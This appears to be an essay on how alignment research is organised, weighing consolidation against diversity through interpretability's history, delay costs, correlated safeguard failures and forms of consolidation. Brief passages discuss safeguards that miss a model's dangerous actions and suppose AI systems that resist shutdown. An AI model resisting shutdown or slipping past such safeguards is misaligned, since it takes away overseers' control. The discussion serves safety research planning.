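Interpretability may be a real example of a field that settled too early. Researchers first tried to understand networks through their neurons, the individual units that respond to particular inputs. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network without enough neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Much of the field therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first.

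In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the evidence. The standard example of superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. In preliminary checks of a newer model, done with better tools, roughly 90% of neurons appeared to have one main job.

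Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the argument a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, support it in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Some outside support comes from Anthropic, where Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts together in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. As testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs.

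If Cammarata is right, this is close to a case of a community dropping a good approach mainly because a few misleading results spread widely. Radomski and colleagues couldn't find such a case in ulcer research. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the early networks, though, so the misleading results weren't purely bad luck, and repeating the same tests would have given the same wrong answer. Researchers may also have been right to put off studying neurons until the tools improved, and it is too early to say whether studying them will make AI safer than the alternatives would.

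Having many separate employers didn't stop the field from moving away from neurons, but it probably made returning to them easier, because Goodfire's researchers didn't have to convince a national director that a settled question was worth reopening.

Separate employers can also shift in the same direction. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems of more direct practical use, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand networks completely, but now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science. Lindsey gives good reasons, including the need to investigate real incidents of AI misbehavior.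 Each team may well have made the right choice for itself, but two of the best-equipped teams have now reduced their work on the same long-term goal, and no one was in a position to ask one of them to continue.

### What delay costs

The models measure search time in rounds, and the harm from each extra round depends on how soon developers need the answer. Suppose developers are split evenly between two methods until the field agrees on one. A field that shares everything agrees after 3 months and picks the better method 85% of the time, while a field with less contact takes 24 months and picks it 95% of the time. The systems that need the method could arrive in any month, and the table shows the chance that a given developer is using the better method when they do.

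| Chance of arrival each month | Field that agrees in 3 months | Field that agrees in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 84% | 90% |
| 1.2% | 84% | 84% |
| 3% | 82% | 72% |

With these figures, the slower field does better only if the chance of arrival is below about 13% a year. Many people closest to the technology expect it sooner than that rate implies. Coefficient Giving is planning for the possibility that AI will transform the world within a few years. Arb Research collected company leaders' dates for fully automated AI research, which range from mid-2027 to 2035. If the earlier dates are right, deliberately reducing contact between alignment groups would be a mistake.

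Delay is less of a problem than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, AI agents can shorten each round. Rosenstock and colleagues' ring of 100 took almost 2,000 rounds to agree, which is under three months at an hour per round, though it would still use a great deal of computing. Second, if funders or managers pay some teams to continue with less popular approaches, a field can keep several approaches going without slowing the exchange of results.

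Nobody knows how much time alignment research has, so research plans should also vary in the timelines they assume. A team that expects two years will choose work that produces results within months, while a team that expects fifteen can try to understand networks completely. Coefficient Giving has one team planning for short timelines while its other AI teams hedge across different ones. A national project set up in response to an emergency would probably find it harder to plan for different timelines, because its leaders would have promised quick results.

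### Safeguards that work together

Developers can use several safeguards at once, so the standard advice to test the rivals and then agree on the best can lead a field to drop a safeguard it needs. Suppose an existing safeguard misses 10% of a model's dangerous actions, and a developer can add one of two others. The first misses only 5%, but the existing safeguard misses all of those too. The second misses 20%, independently of the existing one. Adding the first leaves 5% of dangerous actions undetected, and adding the second leaves 2%. But in a direct comparison, the second misses four times as many actions as the first, so a community of bandit agents would abandon it.

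Dung and Mai (2025) also argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that funders should often prefer a method that fails in different circumstances from existing methods, even if it fails more often. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time will all fail in one of ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and in one of ten if they always fail together.

Real methods fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together, and a small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of adding more. Suppose each method fails in 10% of cases. In 1% of cases they all fail for the same reason, and their other failures are independent. Two methods then fail together 1.8% of the time, three 1.1% and ten 1.0%. After the third method, it makes more sense to work on the common cause than to add a fourth.

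Dung and Mai looked for common causes of failure by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven ways of failing. One is that developers may refuse to accept the higher cost or lower performance of a safe system. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses but also differ in useful ways. Their analysis is theoretical, and nobody has measured how often the techniques would fail together in a highly capable system. They also leave out monitoring and other controls on a trained model, which may fail for different reasons.

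Some pairs of methods can't be combined. Dung and Mai note that training on human ratings fits easily with interpretability tools, but that some other methods require building the model differently from the start. One of these, which the British fund supports, is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. A method that can't be combined with today's may still be worth keeping in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would want another training method that already worked.

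Some of the variety in alignment research should therefore be permanent. A central programme could help by requiring every team to state when its method would fail and funding work on the weaknesses that the methods share. Separate companies have less reason to publish their weaknesses. But a programme that ranked teams by their individual scores would do harm, because it would cut teams that are valuable mainly for catching what the others miss.

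### Spreading out or concentrating

Adam Shimi argued in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that the field needed far more conceptual approaches, and that the little mentoring available steered newcomers towards the few that existed. Shimi's response was Refine, an incubator for people with new ideas. In *Existential risk, creativity & well-adapted science* (2019), the philosopher Adrian Currie argued more generally that scientific careers reward cautious work, while research on threats to humanity's survival needs creativity, so institutions should adjust the incentives to suit the problem.

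OpenAI, whose own research depends on the dominant methods, accepts part of this argument. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that today's methods may not scale as expected, and that outside groups doing "uncorrelated work" would then be especially important. That is a good reason to fund these groups, but a $7.5 million grant is small given how serious such a failure would be.

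The case for concentrating research is that small groups may never get far enough to find out whether an idea works. Resolution argues that AI developers move quickly because they have more resources and faster feedback, and it wants to give alignment theory the same advantages. It plans to gather a "critical mass" of researchers in several connected areas, with close communication between teams and ample computing power. Kitcher's second kind of success curve supports this. If an approach needs twelve people before it can achieve much, three groups totaling eight people would do better to merge and hire more.

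Merging groups that already work on the same approach reduces the variety of ideas only slightly. Merging groups with different approaches reduces it more, and close communication makes them more likely to all follow whichever approach looks best. Resolution will include both kinds of group. It doesn't control the rest of the field, so other researchers need not repeat its mistakes.

The timing of consolidation also matters. *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, an online post, describes a hypothetical late, well-funded effort by dozens of leading scientists, and concludes that it would fail without a shared roadmap. Adding people speeds up conceptual work only so much, so even 40 excellent scientists might not solve the problem in a few years. On this view, researchers should spend the time before such a project narrowing down the possibilities. An organisation can also back several approaches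 and still leave out the best one. A reader's comment on the post argues that the original Manhattan Project should have gambled on centrifuges, which are now the preferred way to enrich uranium.

Even a single employer may have less control than these arguments assume. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that researchers work on what they want to work on. If so, a director would struggle to put everyone on one method, but also to move people to a neglected one. Researchers would be easier to direct in a project that absorbed the whole field, because they could not leave for another employer.

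### Four forms of consolidation

Proposals to consolidate alignment research differ mainly in what they would merge. The table gives the likely effects of four forms of consolidation. None of the evidence comes from merging an entire research field, so it applies to alignment only by analogy.

| Form | Communication | Independent choice | Incentives | Tools | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
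| Pooled money | Changes little | Unusual ideas get fewer chances, unless separate panels can each approve them | Applicants write for one set of reviewers; long grants that tolerate failure encourage risk | Change little, unless grants include computing | Moderate: simulations, an experiment on reviewers and a comparison of grant terms |
| Shared results and computing | Much faster, for good results and misleading ones | Teams still choose, but more of them copy the leader | Building on others' work gets easier, and so does leaving exploration to them | Small groups can do more, but common models and tests create common blind spots | Strongest: many simulations and several randomised experiments, whose results depend on the task |
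| One employer | Fast, unless managers keep teams apart | Managers can protect a neglected approach or close it everywhere | Depend on whether people on losing teams keep their jobs and prospects | Probably standardised, though managers could require variety | Weak to moderate: simulations, correlations in publication data and a few histories |
| Closed state project | Fast among those with clearance, with little outside criticism | A few leaders decide, and outsiders may lose access to the strongest models | The mission replaces publication and public credit; checking leaders' claims may bring little reward | Security rules may allow only a few approved models | Weakest: mainly the Manhattan Project, with no comparison to similar projects that failed |
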